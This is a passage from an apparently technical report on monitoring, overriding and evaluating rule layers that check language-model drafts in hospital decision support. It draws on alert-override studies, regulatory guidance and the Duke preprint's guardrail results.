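The fault did not show up as more harm, because a reply without a valid card breaks the format rule whatever its medical content. The model could no longer write a valid card, so repairs usually failed and users got only the fixed message that replaces withheld output. That message breaks no rules, so the rate of violations reaching users stayed low while they received fewer useful answers.

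The main text of the preprint does not give the share of replies that the rule layer withheld in these three tests, but that share can be large. Qwen 7B, another model in the study, produced 88 malformed cards in 200 cases. With the rule layer on, a violation reached the user in 3.0% of its cases, but only 21.5% of its replies got through.

Fine-tuning a model can also change how many replies the rule layer allows without changing how many violations reach the user. On HealthBench Hard, a separate set of 1,000 cases, no violations reached the user with either the original Llama model or a fine-tuned version, but the rule layer allowed 9.8% of the original model's replies and 64.3% of the fine-tuned model's. A hospital that monitored only harm would miss this difference.

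Wu and colleagues conclude that the first round of fine-tuning left the model's clinical reasoning intact, based on a breakdown of violations by type in which most of the new failures concerned format. But the breakdown can't rule out worse medical advice, because the rules do not check whether a diagnosis is correct.

### Numbers to watch

A hospital needs several measures because each of these faults shows up in a different one.

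| Measure | How often to check | What a change may mean |
|---|---|---|
| Firings of each rule per 1,000 drafts | Weekly | A fall may mean a silent failure, and a rise may mean a wrong code or a worse model |
| Allow rate, the share of drafts that reach the user | Daily | A fall often means that the model's format has changed |
| Repair success, the share of repairs that lead to "allow" | Weekly | A fall suggests that the model no longer follows repair instructions |
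| False blocks on a fixed test set | Nightly, and after every change | Any new false block means that something in the rule layer has changed |
| Time since each rule last fired | Monthly | A long silence may mean that the rule is broken, redundant or rarely needed |

Suppose the rule layer normally allows 95% of 400 drafts a day. Chance alone would rarely take the allow rate below about 92%, so a lower rate deserves attention the same day. The software should also record why it withheld each draft. An increase in escalations for missing eGFR results suggests a problem at the laboratory, while an increase in unreadable cards suggests a problem with the model.

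The fixed test set should contain stored drafts with their patient facts, including both drafts the rules should allow and drafts they should stop. Because the drafts never change, a different verdict must come from a change in the rules or in the software that reads the drafts. A second test set should contain stored requests that the live model answers afresh, which will reveal changes in the model.

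If a rule covers a rare event, the time since it last fired is hard to interpret. A working rule that fires once a year on average has a 37% chance of not firing in a given year. Staff can check such a rule by sending a fictional patient through the live system, for instance one who takes metformin and has an eGFR of 25.

They should recreate this test patient each time, using the same ordering and laboratory screens as for real patients. At the Boston hospital, a test patient created before the amiodarone code changed would still have had the old code and kept triggering the alert.

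The hospital should keep one dated list of all changes to the model, its instructions, the drug database, laboratory codes and rules. The software should add entries automatically, because the Boston staff recorded their edits by hand and missed some.

### A sudden drop in firings

Suppose the hospital's assistant writes 2,800 drafts a week and the metformin rule fires on 16.8 of them on average. If the firings are independent, their standard deviation is roughly the square root of the average, or 4.1. A common control limit is three standard deviations below the average:

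16.8 − 3 × 4.1 = 4.5

The rule fires 15, 19, 17 and 14 times in four successive weeks. A new model version goes live, and the rule fires 3 times the following week. A count below the limit would occur by chance only about once in 5,000 weeks, so the team investigates.

1. They check that the number of drafts and the number of patients with an eGFR below 30 are about the same as before.
2. They run stored drafts from the old model through the rule layer. The rule still fires on all the drafts it should, so the executor and the eGFR data are working.
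3. A pharmacist reads every draft the new model wrote that week for a patient with an eGFR below 30. In 12 of them, the model advised a patient on metformin to "continue current oral therapy".

The software had not recognised this phrase as a recommendation of metformin. The team restores the old model, has the software treat such phrases as unknown, and calls the doctors of those 12 patients. The same drop in the firing rate would have been good news if the pharmacist had found that the new model no longer recommended metformin to these patients, so the team cannot tell from the firing rate alone whether a drop is good or bad.

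Kassakian and colleagues found a similar drop in how often an alert about enoxaparin, an anticoagulant, fired. It had fired 60 to 100 times a month for several years, then fewer than 10. The alert checked for a dummy drug record that redirected doctors to a set of standard orders, but a new pharmacy list had replaced the dummy with the real drug. The alert still fired occasionally because some doctors had saved the dummy record among their favourites.

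They also tested control charts on 154 of the alerts, using the three-standard-deviation limit and three further tests for unusual runs. The charts flagged 18 of the 19 anomalies that an expert picked out by eye, along with 44 alerts that the expert considered normal. A hospital can therefore expect to investigate two or three false alarms for each real anomaly.

The length of the counting period also matters. The metformin rule fires 2.4 times a day on average, so the daily limit would be below zero, and even a day without firings would not trigger an alarm. Weekly counts would reveal a near-total failure, but if the rate halved, they would fall below the limit in only about 8% of weeks. A four-week total would reveal the same halving more than 90% of the time, but the team would have to wait longer for it.

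### Slow declines and harmless changes

Control limits work poorly for gradual failures such as the one in the amiodarone alert. Ray, McEvoy and colleagues (2018), in *Using statistical anomaly detection models to find clinical decision support malfunctions*, tried six statistical methods on four alerts with known faults. Five methods detected the faults in the lead alert and a pneumococcal vaccine alert. The researchers report detection of the amiodarone fault only for the sixth, E-Divisive with Median.

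A cumulative sum, or CUSUM, is a simpler way to find small, lasting changes. *Detecting change in comparison to peers in NHS prescribing data* adapts it to compare English medical practices with their peers, and notes that it can detect small changes over time that standard control charts miss. For the metformin rule, the team could add up each week's shortfall:

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + 14.4 − xₜ)

Here xₜ is the number of firings in week t. The value 14.4 is a little below the normal average of 16.8, so that ordinary variation does not accumulate. The team investigates when S exceeds 16, about four standard deviations. If firings fall to 12 a week, S grows by 2.4 a week on average and triggers an alarm after about seven weeks. The ordinary weekly limit would catch such a fall in fewer than 1% of weeks.

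Some changes in how often an alert fires come from changes in care and need no repair to the software. Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts*, screened about 1,500 alerts at the Mayo Clinic, a US hospital group. An alert for missing isolation precautions began firing much more often in April 2023. The technical staff found no error in its logic and no change to the software. Interviews with clinical staff linked the rise partly to the end of universal masking for COVID-19 at about the same time. Anyone investigating an anomaly should therefore talk to clinicians as well as read the code.

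### Retesting when the model changes

A hospital that uses a vendor's model should request a fixed, dated version if the vendor offers one, because a general name such as "latest" can switch to a different model overnight. A fixed version only postpones the change, since vendors retire models on their own schedules. Anthropic, for example, has promised customers at least 60 days' notice before it retires a publicly released model. It said it would not retire Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the five models in the Duke study, before 29 September 2026, a date that has now passed. A hospital can keep an open-weight model on its own computers indefinitely, but then has to maintain it.

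Sixty days is enough for a retest only if the test cases are ready before the notice arrives. The retest can concentrate on the parts where the model extracts patient facts, writes the draft or fills in structured fields. The interface may also need changes. Meditron 7B, a medical model, could not reliably produce safety cards, so Wu and colleagues had to simplify its prompts and extract the cards with separate software.

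The most informative test is to give the same requests to the old and new models and compare the rule layer's verdicts on their drafts. Suppose the verdicts differ in 14 of 1,200 cases. In 12 of them, the rule layer allowed the old model's draft but withheld the new model's, and in 2 it did the reverse. If both models were equally likely to have a draft withheld, each difference would be like a coin toss, and a split at least this uneven would occur only 1.3% of the time. This calculation is McNemar's exact test, which Wu and colleagues used to compare their model before and after fine-tuning.

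The statistics show whether the models differ overall, but someone still has to read the 14 pairs of drafts. The 12 newly withheld drafts may contain real errors, or the rules may have blocked them by mistake. If either of the 2 newly allowed drafts recommends metformin at an eGFR of 25, the hospital should delay the update regardless of the statistics.

The hospital should also avoid changing the model and the rules on the same day, since it would be hard to tell which change caused a problem. A smaller version of this comparison is worth running after any edit to the model's instructions.

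### When a better model makes a rule redundant

A newer model may stop recommending metformin to patients with failing kidneys, and the rule against it will then never fire. To find out whether the rule is still needed, the team can switch it off in a test copy of the system and count the unsafe drafts. Lu and colleagues tested the components of their lung cancer system in a similar way. As in testing before release, finding no metformin recommendations in about 1,200 drafts for patients with an eGFR below 30 would suggest a failure rate below 1 in 400.

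That result applies only to the model version the team tested. The next version, or the same version with edited instructions, may behave differently. The metformin rule takes few resources to run and rarely blocks an acceptable draft, so a hospital should keep it even if it never fires. The case for retiring a rule is stronger when it prevents only minor harm and either causes many false blocks or needs frequent updates.

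A cautious way to retire a rule is to return it to silent running for a few months. If it catches nothing important, its owner can ask the clinicians who approved it to agree to its removal. The team should archive the rule and its test cases and run the tests on every new model. If the old error returns, the team can restore the rule within hours.

### When the model is right and the rule is wrong

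Sometimes the rule layer withholds a draft that a clinician judges to be correct. With explicit rules, the team can find out why. Lyu and colleagues say that disagreements between their rule layer and a model acting as judge can be traced to a named fact, the rule base or the rule's intended clinical meaning. For the metformin rule, these might look as follows:

| Source of the error | Example | Correction |
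|---|---|---|
| A fact | The software used a creatinine clearance of 25 as the eGFR | Correct the data source and leave the rule alone |
| The code | A programmer typed 50 instead of 30 | Correct the code and add a test case |
| The intended meaning | The rule blocks "restart metformin if her eGFR recovers to 50" | Have the clinicians decide whether the rule should cover conditional advice |

Medical advice may also have changed. A model trained after a label revision may reflect the new advice while the rule still enforces the old, so a sudden run of similar disagreements between the two is a good reason to check the rule's source. The model's answer alone is not enough evidence, because it may be wrong even if stated confidently.

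While a rule is under review, the software should not let the model bypass it. The software continues to withhold the draft, and the treating doctor decides what the patient needs that day. The rule's owner checks the source and, if the rule is wrong, submits a correction through the normal or emergency approval process. The hospital should also search its logs for other patients affected by the same error.

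## Letting clinicians override a rule

Doctors still have to treat patients while a rule's owner investigates a complaint about it. A rule that nobody can override may harm a patient whose case its writers did not foresee. Letting doctors override the rule allows them to give such a patient the right drug, but it also allows a tired doctor to dismiss the rule without reading it, and the rule protects nobody if everyone dismisses it. Most of the evidence on this dilemma comes from ordinary prescribing alerts.

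### A nearly hard stop in Philadelphia

Patients who take the anticoagulant warfarin with the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole are much more likely to bleed. In August 2006, Brian Strom and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania began a trial of a stricter alert for this combination, randomising 1,981 clinicians at two academic hospitals. In one group, the software blocked the order unless the clinician certified that the patient needed both drugs, using what Penn Medicine calls "a deliberately inconvenient method". In the other group, a pharmacist intervened, as usual.

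With the nearly hard stop, clinicians gave up the order (did not reorder the drug within ten minutes) after 57.2% of 194 alerts, compared with 13.5% of 148 alerts in the control group. The university's ethics board had at first rejected the study because it thought the new alert would so obviously work that leaving a control group with the pharmacist would be unethical. The board ended the trial after six months because four patients had waited for a drug they needed immediately. Two had waited for the antibiotic and two for warfarin, but none came to harm.

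At the control group's rate, clinicians would have given up about 26 of the 194 orders instead of 111. The stricter alert therefore stopped about 85 more orders and caused four delays, or roughly 21 stopped orders for each delay. Whether the benefit outweighed the harm depends on how many bleeds the alert prevented, which the trial did not measure. Some of the 85 patients may also have needed both drugs. After the trial, the hospitals went back to having a pharmacist call the doctor. About 300 patients a year still received the combination, sometimes for good reason, as in some people with HIV.

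A milder alert was much less effective. Strom, Schinnar and colleagues (2010), in *Randomized clinical trial of a customized electronic alert requiring an affirmative response*, tested a warning against prescribing warfarin with anti-inflammatory painkillers. Clinicians had to respond to it before continuing, but it worked no better than the commercial alert that they could ignore. Requiring an extra click seems to change little. The inconvenience that made the nearly hard stop effective probably also caused its delays.

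### Fewer alerts in Dutch intensive care

Another approach is to show doctors fewer alerts and leave them free to override them. Bakker, Klopotowska and colleagues, in *The effect of computerised decision support alerts tailored to intensive care* (2024), tested this in nine Dutch intensive care units with a stepped-wedge trial, in which units switch from their existing arrangement to the new one at different times, in random order. After the switch, the software warned only about drug interactions that posed a high risk in intensive care.

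The trial included 9,887 patients. They received an average of 26.2 high-risk combinations per 1,000 drug administrations with the tailored alerts and 35.6 without them. The crude reduction was 26%, but a fairer estimate is 12% (95% confidence interval 5% to 18%), which adjusts for differences between units and patients. Healthcare in Europe's *Reducing high-risk drug combinations in the ICU* adds that doctors monitored patients better when a combination was unavoidable, and that stays in intensive care became shorter.

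Only five of the nine units had interaction alerts before the trial, so some of the benefit in the other four may have come from having alerts at all. The alerts were also tailored to intensive care, not to each patient's history. For a rule layer, the trial mainly supports removing low-value rules before trying to make doctors take the remaining ones more seriously.

### Override rates and what they hide

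*Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviews 23 studies of how often clinicians overrode alerts. In most of them, pharmacists or doctors also checked a sample of patient records and judged whether the overrides were appropriate.

| Type of alert | Share overridden | Share of overrides judged appropriate |
|---|---|---|
| Drug allergy | 46–95% | 63–100% |
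| Drug interaction | 56–96% | 0–95% |
| Dose | 82–97% | 44–89% |
| Kidney function | 74–97% | 27–88% |

The kidney alerts are the closest match to the metformin rules, and their range is even wider than the summary figures suggest, because one study in the review judged only 12% of these overrides appropriate. Two studies in intensive care judged 27% and 87.5% of overrides appropriate. A high override rate can therefore occur whether doctors are nearly always right to override or mostly wrong.

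Clinicians are right to override some alerts. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses* describes a review of 382 alerts, of which 7.3% were clinically relevant. The researchers picked the 20 drugs with the most frequently overridden alerts, so the sample represents the worst alerts in the system. In a more typical sample, Slight, Seger and colleagues (2013), in *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, found that primary care doctors overrode about 60% of drug interaction alerts, and that 68% of the overrides they reviewed were appropriate, while almost a third were not.

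Useless alerts also make useful ones less effective, because clinicians who see too many stop reading them (alert fatigue). *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* describes how clinicians can get into the habit of overriding alerts, including ones that could prevent harm. At two Saudi hospitals, the software produced 323 alerts for every 100 medicines ordered for inpatients. Across all departments, clinicians overrode 95% of alerts and gave no reason for 37.7%, according to *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts*.

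The reasons clinicians do give can be hard to interpret. Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari (2023), in *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems*, found that "will monitor as recommended" was the most common, at 33%. This is a good reason if the doctor then orders the recommended blood test, but it is also easy to pick from a menu without following up.

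Evidence that alerts help patients is weaker than evidence that they change prescribing. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* reviewed 69 studies and found that almost all reported better prescribing. It considered the one study of kidney dosing compelling evidence that alerts also improve patient outcomes. But it cites another study in which surgical infections rose after a hospital introduced an alert to shorten courses of preventive antibiotics. *Effect of electronic drug-drug interaction alerts on patient and clinician outcomes* calls the effect of these alerts on outcomes unproven.

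### Differences with a language model

An ordinary alert appears just after the doctor has decided to do something, whereas a rule layer checks a model's draft, usually before she has formed a view. She has less reason to defend the draft, so the 90% override rates seen with ordinary alerts may not apply. She may also have nothing to override, because the model can repair the draft before she sees it. If a soft rule triggers a repair that removes metformin, a doctor whose patient should have had it never learns that it was an option. When a soft rule fires, the software should therefore show the doctor what it removed and why.

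Free text makes overrides harder to record. An ordinary alert concerns one order, and the software logs whether the doctor went ahead with it. A model's draft might contain a dozen recommendations in a few paragraphs. If the doctor deletes a sentence and types "start metformin 500 mg", the log shows an edit, but nobody can count it as an override of a particular rule. Separate fields for each drug and action solve most of this problem, as they do when checking the output.

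A model can also produce a convincing argument for a wrong answer. Automation bias, or over-reliance on a computer's suggestions, affects even doctors who know about it. In *Automation bias in large language model-assisted diagnostic reasoning among physicians trained in AI literacy*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave six written cases to 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training on AI. One group saw correct suggestions from ChatGPT, while the other saw suggestions with deliberate errors in three cases. Diagnostic accuracy was 14 percentage points lower in the second group. Zheng and colleagues cite this result as a reason to enforce constraints in software.

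The 14-point difference is between physicians' performance with bad advice and with good advice, so it does not show how they would have done without a model. The advice also contained errors in half the cases, far more than a hospital would tolerate. The trial measures how easily wrong suggestions mislead trained physicians, but it is a poor guide to how often this would happen on a ward.

Explanations do not reliably help clinicians judge AI recommendations. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises two studies. In one, by Jabbour and colleagues, biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and adding visual explanations did not remove the effect. In the other, by Umerenkov and colleagues, explanations made physicians more likely to agree with a diagnosis, even though the explanations contained errors.

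Doctors also reject good advice, and an override button lets them act on their judgement without improving it. In a test of a reasoning model, *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (2026) counted 67 cases in which physicians trusted a wrong output and 37 in which they distrusted a correct one. Physicians made fewer of these errors with an agentic model, whose use of tools they could check.

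Withholding a draft can mislead doctors in another way. According to *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025), holding back an AI's less certain predictions reduced the harm from automation bias overall but increased false negatives. A doctor who receives no suggestion may take this to mean nothing is wrong, so the message that replaces a withheld draft should say that the question is still open.

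The last difference is the number of cases. At 400 drafts a day, a rule layer that withholds 5% leaves clinicians 20 decisions, or an hour's work at three minutes each. If the hospital extends the assistant to every ward and drafts rise to 8,000 a day, the same rate leaves 400 decisions, or 20 hours' work. Unless the hospital adds reviewers or removes low-value rules, clinicians will soon spend only a few seconds on each decision.

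### What an override should require

Consider the soft rule against starting metformin when the eGFR is between 30 and 45. A doctor wants to start it for a 58-year-old man whose eGFR has stayed close to 41 for two years and who could not tolerate two other drugs. Her override might leave this record:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Rule | Starting metformin at an eGFR of 30–45, version 1.2 |
| Facts at the time | eGFR 41 three days ago; 42 and 40 in the two previous years |
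| Reason | Stable kidney function; side effects from two alternatives |
| Signer | The treating doctor, under her own login |
| Scope | This patient only, up to 1,000 mg a day |
| Follow-up | eGFR test ordered for three months from now |
| Ends | At the next eGFR result, or after four months |

The doctor should pick the reason for an override from a short menu, with room for a sentence of free text. The menu makes overrides easy to count, and the sentence shows whether the doctor was thinking about this patient. If the doctor picks "will monitor", the software should offer to order the relevant test and later check that someone did it. The model should never draft the reason, because it could write a convincing one for any override.

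The clinician who signs an override has to be allowed to prescribe the drug and be responsible for the patient. A shared ward login is not enough, because it doesn't show who signed. In a product for patients, the user should not be able to override a rule.

A time limit stops one sensible decision from becoming permanent. The man's kidney function may get worse, and a doctor who sees him next year may not know that anyone made an exception. A new test result is a better trigger for ending the override than a date alone, because it is most likely to change the decision. When the override ends, the software should prompt his doctor to renew it or reconsider the drug. The override should also cover only the rule it names. If his eGFR falls to 28, the hard rule applies even if a doctor has overridden the soft one.

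If a mistake in overriding a soft rule could kill or disable the patient, a second clinician should agree before the software releases the recommendation. The rule on prescribing warfarin with trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole is a good candidate for this check. The second clinician should see the patient's facts and the rule before reading the model's argument or the first doctor's reason, or she may simply agree with them. The Philadelphia trial showed that waiting can be dangerous, so the doctor must be able to prescribe urgently outside the assistant, with a pharmacist checking the order immediately afterwards.

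Every override should also reach the rule's owner. The hospital could require a review when doctors give the same reason ten times in three months, or when they override a rule more often than they follow it. These thresholds are a matter of judgement and depend on how often the rule fires. More importantly, the owner should have to reply by a fixed date with either a proposed revision or an explanation for keeping the rule. Doctors have little incentive to explain their overrides carefully if nobody reads the explanations.

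### Telling a bad rule from a careless habit

Suppose the soft metformin rule fires 200 times in six months and doctors override it 140 times. That 70% override rate doesn't show whether the rule is bad or the doctors are careless, so someone has to read the patient records.

*Understanding physicians' behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients* offers a useful model for reviewing overrides. The researchers sampled 300 overrides of alerts about drugs that can damage the kidneys, 200 from the doctors who overrode most often and 100 from everyone else. One researcher gathered the facts from each record, a physician judged the case, and a third person settled disagreements. The reviewers did not know any doctor's override rate.

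The hospital does the same on a smaller scale. Four of its 24 doctors override almost every time, so the reviewers take 40 overrides from those four and 40 from the other 20.

| | Four frequent overriders | Other 20 doctors |
|---|---|---|
| Times the rule fired | 80 | 120 |
| Overrides | 76 (95%) | 64 (53%) |
| Median time before overriding | 3 seconds | 40 seconds |
| Appropriate, of 40 reviewed | 12 (30%) | 34 (85%) |
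| Follow-up eGFR done, of 40 reviewed | 9 | 36 |

To estimate the share of all overrides that were appropriate, the team weights each group by its number of overrides:

(76 × 0.30 + 64 × 0.85) / 140 ≈ 55%

On its own, this figure would suggest a mediocre rule and somewhat careless doctors. The separate figures show two different problems, and the gap between 30% and 85% is much too large to be due to chance.

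The rule is too broad. Of the other doctors' 34 appropriate overrides, 29 were for patients whose eGFR had stayed between 40 and 45 for at least a year. The rule's owner proposes an exception for these patients, which then goes through the usual approval and tests.

The four doctors habitually override the prompt after three seconds, which is too short to read it. A pharmacist first checks the 28 patients whose overrides the reviewers judged inappropriate, because some may need a different drug, and then talks to the doctors. Their clinic's screen might hide the eGFR, or the prompt might appear when the next patient is already in the room, so the cause may not be laziness.

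The team should also read some of the 60 cases in which doctors followed the rule. Never overriding a rule may be a sign of inattention, as always overriding it may be. If many of these patients also had a stable eGFR above 40, the rule has been keeping a suitable drug from them, and the override log alone would not show this. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians’ Responses* included this kind of review, covering 182 alerts that doctors had not overridden.

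After the exception takes effect, the careful doctors should override the rule much less often, because the software no longer stops them in the cases where they were right. If the four frequent overriders still override it 95% of the time, the new exception has not affected their habit.

### The FDA's test of independent review

The FDA sets out which decision support software is exempt from US medical device law in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance that it published on 6 January and reissued on 29 January. It replaces a 2022 version and is not legally binding. Software for health professionals is not a device if it meets four criteria:

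1. It does not analyse medical images, or signals such as a heart tracing.
2. It works with medical information of the kind that clinicians normally discuss, such as a laboratory result or a guideline.
3. It supports or provides recommendations to a health professional, without replacing or directing her judgement.
4. It lets her independently review the basis of each recommendation, so that she does not rely primarily on the software.

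A simple warning about metformin and kidney failure probably meets all four criteria. The FDA gives a similar example, software that tells a doctor not to prescribe certain beta blockers to a patient with asthma. An assistant that writes a whole diabetes plan is a harder case. Software that gives one specific treatment instruction fails the third criterion, but the FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules when only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. Software that makes recommendations to patients is a device.

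The FDA recommends that software meet the fourth criterion by describing in plain language how it works, what data it needs and how well it performed in studies. The software should also show the relevant facts about the patient and note any that are missing. A rule layer can do this well for decisions based on rules, because it can display the rule, the eGFR and the date. The model still writes the rest of the plan, and a fluent justification in that text may not be the actual basis for the recommendation.

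The FDA also considers how automated the software is and how urgent the decision is. Faruq and Deoras (2026), in *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, explain that automation bias can lead a clinician to follow wrong advice, or to miss something because the software did not prompt her. They add that the bias gets worse when she has no time to consider other information. Software for time-critical decisions therefore fails the fourth criterion. The 2022 guidance placed this limit under the third criterion, so the revision mostly moves it. Covington's *5 key takeaways from FDA's revised clinical decision support (CDS) software guidance* (2026) points out that the FDA still does not define "time-critical".

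A criterion in the guidance is whether the clinician can review the basis of a recommendation, but the trials of automation bias suggest that many will not do so adequately even with enough time. A hospital that relies on the exemption should therefore measure how its doctors respond to wrong drafts, for example by adding a few deliberate errors to training cases.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

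The European Union's AI Act regulates oversight more directly. Article 14 requires the provider of a high-risk AI system to design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. They must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias and interpret the output correctly. They must also be able to disregard, override or reverse the output, and to stop the system safely. Under Article 26, the organisation using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

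A hard rule on the assistant's output does not appear to conflict with Article 14, because the doctor can still prescribe the drug herself. It might conflict if the hospital connected the rule to its prescribing system and left her no other way to order the drug.

These duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed them (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that the Act lists by their use, such as software for triaging emergency patients, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already covers, which include many medical devices. A hospital buying an assistant now may well still be using it then, so it should ask the vendor how a doctor can override the output and what record the override leaves.

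## Measuring whether the rules make care safer

To know whether its rules protect patients, a hospital needs more than a log of every blocked draft and override. It also has to find the harmful drafts that the rules let through, which may never prompt a complaint, and count the good drafts that the rules withheld.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. An assistant makes 10,000 recommendations, and 200 of them break a rule, for instance by recommending metformin to a patient with an eGFR of 25. Reviewers check every recommendation against the patient's record and compare their findings with what the rule layer did:

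| | Withheld | Allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breaks a rule | 171 | 29 | 200 |
| Breaks no rule | 98 | 9,702 | 9,800 |
| Total | 269 | 9,731 | 10,000 |

The layer missed 29 because it had a wrong patient fact or did not recognise what the draft recommended. The table gives three rates:

- Sensitivity, the share of rule-breaking recommendations that the layer catches, is 171 / 200 = 85.5%.
- The false-block rate, the share of rule-abiding recommendations that it withholds, is 98 / 9,800 = 1.0%.
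- The share of blocks that were right is 171 / 269 = 64%.

A pharmacist who read 269 randomly chosen drafts would expect to find only about five that break a rule, so the layer helps her use her time well.

The share of blocks that are right depends on the model as well as the rules. Suppose the hospital switches to a better model that breaks a rule in only 20 of 10,000 recommendations. At the same sensitivity and false-block rate, the layer catches 17 of these and wrongly withholds about 100 others, so only 15% of its blocks are right. The rules work as well as before, but doctors may stop reading the explanations because most blocks are now mistakes.

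None of these rates covers harm that the rules do not address. Suppose another 120 recommendations are harmful for other reasons, such as a missed diagnosis, and the layer allows them all. If the 200 that break a rule are harmful too, the results look like this:

| | Without the rules | With the rules |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendations that break a rule | 200 of 10,000 (2.0%) | 29 of 9,731 (0.3%) |
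| Harmful recommendations | 320 of 10,000 (3.2%) | 149 of 9,731 (1.5%) |

Rule-breaking falls by 85%, but harmful recommendations fall by only about half. An evaluation that reports only the first row leaves out 120 of the 149 harmful recommendations that still reach users.

As in a replay of past records, reviewers who read only the withheld drafts can measure the share of blocks that were right, but not the rules' sensitivity or the residual harm. In this example, a random sample of 500 allowed drafts would contain about six harmful drafts that no rule covers and one or two that the rules should have caught.

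### The Duke study's results

The August 2026 Duke preprint by Wu and colleagues gives unusually detailed figures for a rule layer around several models. The layer has 15 rules. Fourteen belong to five groups, called gates, which run in a fixed order, and the remaining rule is the limit on repairs.

| Gate | Rules | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Format | 1 | The safety card must be complete and readable |
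| Authority | 3 | A reply sent to a patient must not contain a diagnosis |
| Completeness | 4 | If the inputs contradict each other, the model must ask for clarification or escalate |
| Tool use | 2 | The patient identifier in a tool call must match the current session |
| Consistency | 4 | Removing a fact from a case must not make the advice more specific |

The consistency gate needs two versions of the same case, so it is mainly useful in testing. None of the rules names a drug, so a draft that recommends metformin at an eGFR of 25 could pass every gate if it went to a doctor and had a valid safety card and a tool-verified source.

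Wu and colleagues tested five models on 200 synthetic cases, 25 in each of eight categories of harm, such as missed emergencies and medication errors. Experts wrote ten cases for each category, and GPT-5.2 expanded them into variants. The main outcome was the violation rate, the share of outputs reaching the user that break at least one rule.

The researchers measured this rate with and without a handoff to a clinician. With the handoff, a fixed message replaced any output that the layer blocked or escalated, while without it the user received that output. No clinician handled any cases, so the study assumes that one would have dealt with each case safely and on time.

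The table gives results with repairs and with extra prompts that guide the model back to the required format:

| Model | Violations, no rule layer | Violations, layer with handoff | Violations, layer without handoff | Outputs allowed, with handoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 65.0% | 2.5% | 49.5% | 51.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.5% | 1.0% | 35.0% | 65.0% |
| Meditron 7B | 24.0% | 3.5% | 20.5% | 81.0% |
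| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 11.0% | 0.0% | 0.5% | 98.5% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 6.5% | 1.0% | 1.0% | 99.5% |

With the handoff, Qwen's rate is 2.5% and Sonnet's is 0.0%, but Qwen's is low because nearly half of its outputs are withheld. At 400 drafts a day and three minutes per withheld draft, reviewers would spend almost ten hours a day on Qwen's drafts and about 18 minutes on Sonnet's. Without the extra format prompts, the layer allowed 99.5% of Sonnet's outputs, with no violations.

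Qwen's 49.5% violation rate without the handoff is less informative than it appears, because removing the handoff releases the 48.5% of Qwen's outputs that the layer withheld for breaking a rule. The violation rate therefore has to be close to 48.5%.

Violations also vary in how dangerous they are. A correct treatment recommendation breaks a rule if no tool has verified a source for it, while a mismatched patient identifier could be serious. This layer blocks an output without attempting a repair only when the identifier is mismatched, and it blocked 69 of Llama's 200 outputs. This implies that Llama gave a wrong identifier in about a third of cases, although some of these may have been mistakes in filling in the safety card.

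In a simpler configuration, the layer only blocks and never triggers a repair. Without the handoff, users of this version should see exactly what the model wrote, so its violation rate should match the rate with no rule layer. But for Qwen the rate was 82.0% with the blocking layer and 65.0% with no layer, and for Llama it was 45.5% and 62.5%. These gaps are larger than chance would usually produce, and the main text does not explain them. The broad ranking of the models is therefore more reliable than the exact differences between them.

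Wu and colleagues also trained a statistical classifier to pick out risky outputs before repair. Its AUC was 0.632 (chance is 0.5), and it added nothing to the rules.

### Results from three hospital sites

A larger test used Llama 3.1 70B and 2,935 scenarios based on records from Emory, Grady and Colorado hospitals. Without the rule layer, 24.9% of outputs broke a rule. The rate was 2.4% with repairs but no handoff, and 0.0% with both. With both, the layer allowed 98.0% of outputs. The smaller Llama 8B model also reached 0.0% with the handoff, but the layer allowed only about 36% of its outputs.

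Wu and colleagues then made the cases harder. In one set they removed important clinical data, and in another they added language in which a clinician tries to override the rules. The rate with the handoff stayed at 0.0%.

The 2,935 scenarios come from only 645 patient encounters, or about 4.6 per encounter, so they are not independent tests. If a model misreads one patient's record, it may fail on several scenarios at once. A standard correction for this is

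effective sample size = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where n is the number of scenarios, m is the number per encounter and ρ is how strongly results from the same encounter agree, from 0 to 1. With no violations, the 95% upper bound on the true rate is about 3 divided by the effective sample size:

| Agreement within an encounter (ρ) | Effective sample size | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,935 | 0.10% |
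| 0.5 | about 1,060 | 0.28% |
| 1 | 645 | 0.47% |

Even the highest bound is low. The overlap between scenarios is therefore a minor weakness compared with the study's choice of outcome.

### Compliance and clinical safety

The Duke study measures compliance with the same rules that filter the output. The layer withholds outputs that break a rule, and the researchers count violations among the rest. A rate near zero with the handoff shows that the software works as designed, but it is little evidence of whether patients are safer. Some violations still get through, probably because three of the consistency rules only flag an output for review.

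Testing the metformin rule with the same software that enforces it would miss the rule's most dangerous failures. If the software does not recognise that "continue her usual tablets" refers to metformin, it allows the draft and later scores it as compliant.

Wu and colleagues had one emergency physician independently review 50 outputs from the Llama 70B test without knowing the layer's verdicts. Of the 30 outputs the layer had allowed, the physician judged 5 potentially harmful (16.7%, 95% confidence interval 7% to 34%), including 2 potentially catastrophic ones. The errors included misread laboratory results, a missed acute neurological problem and an unsuitable drug.

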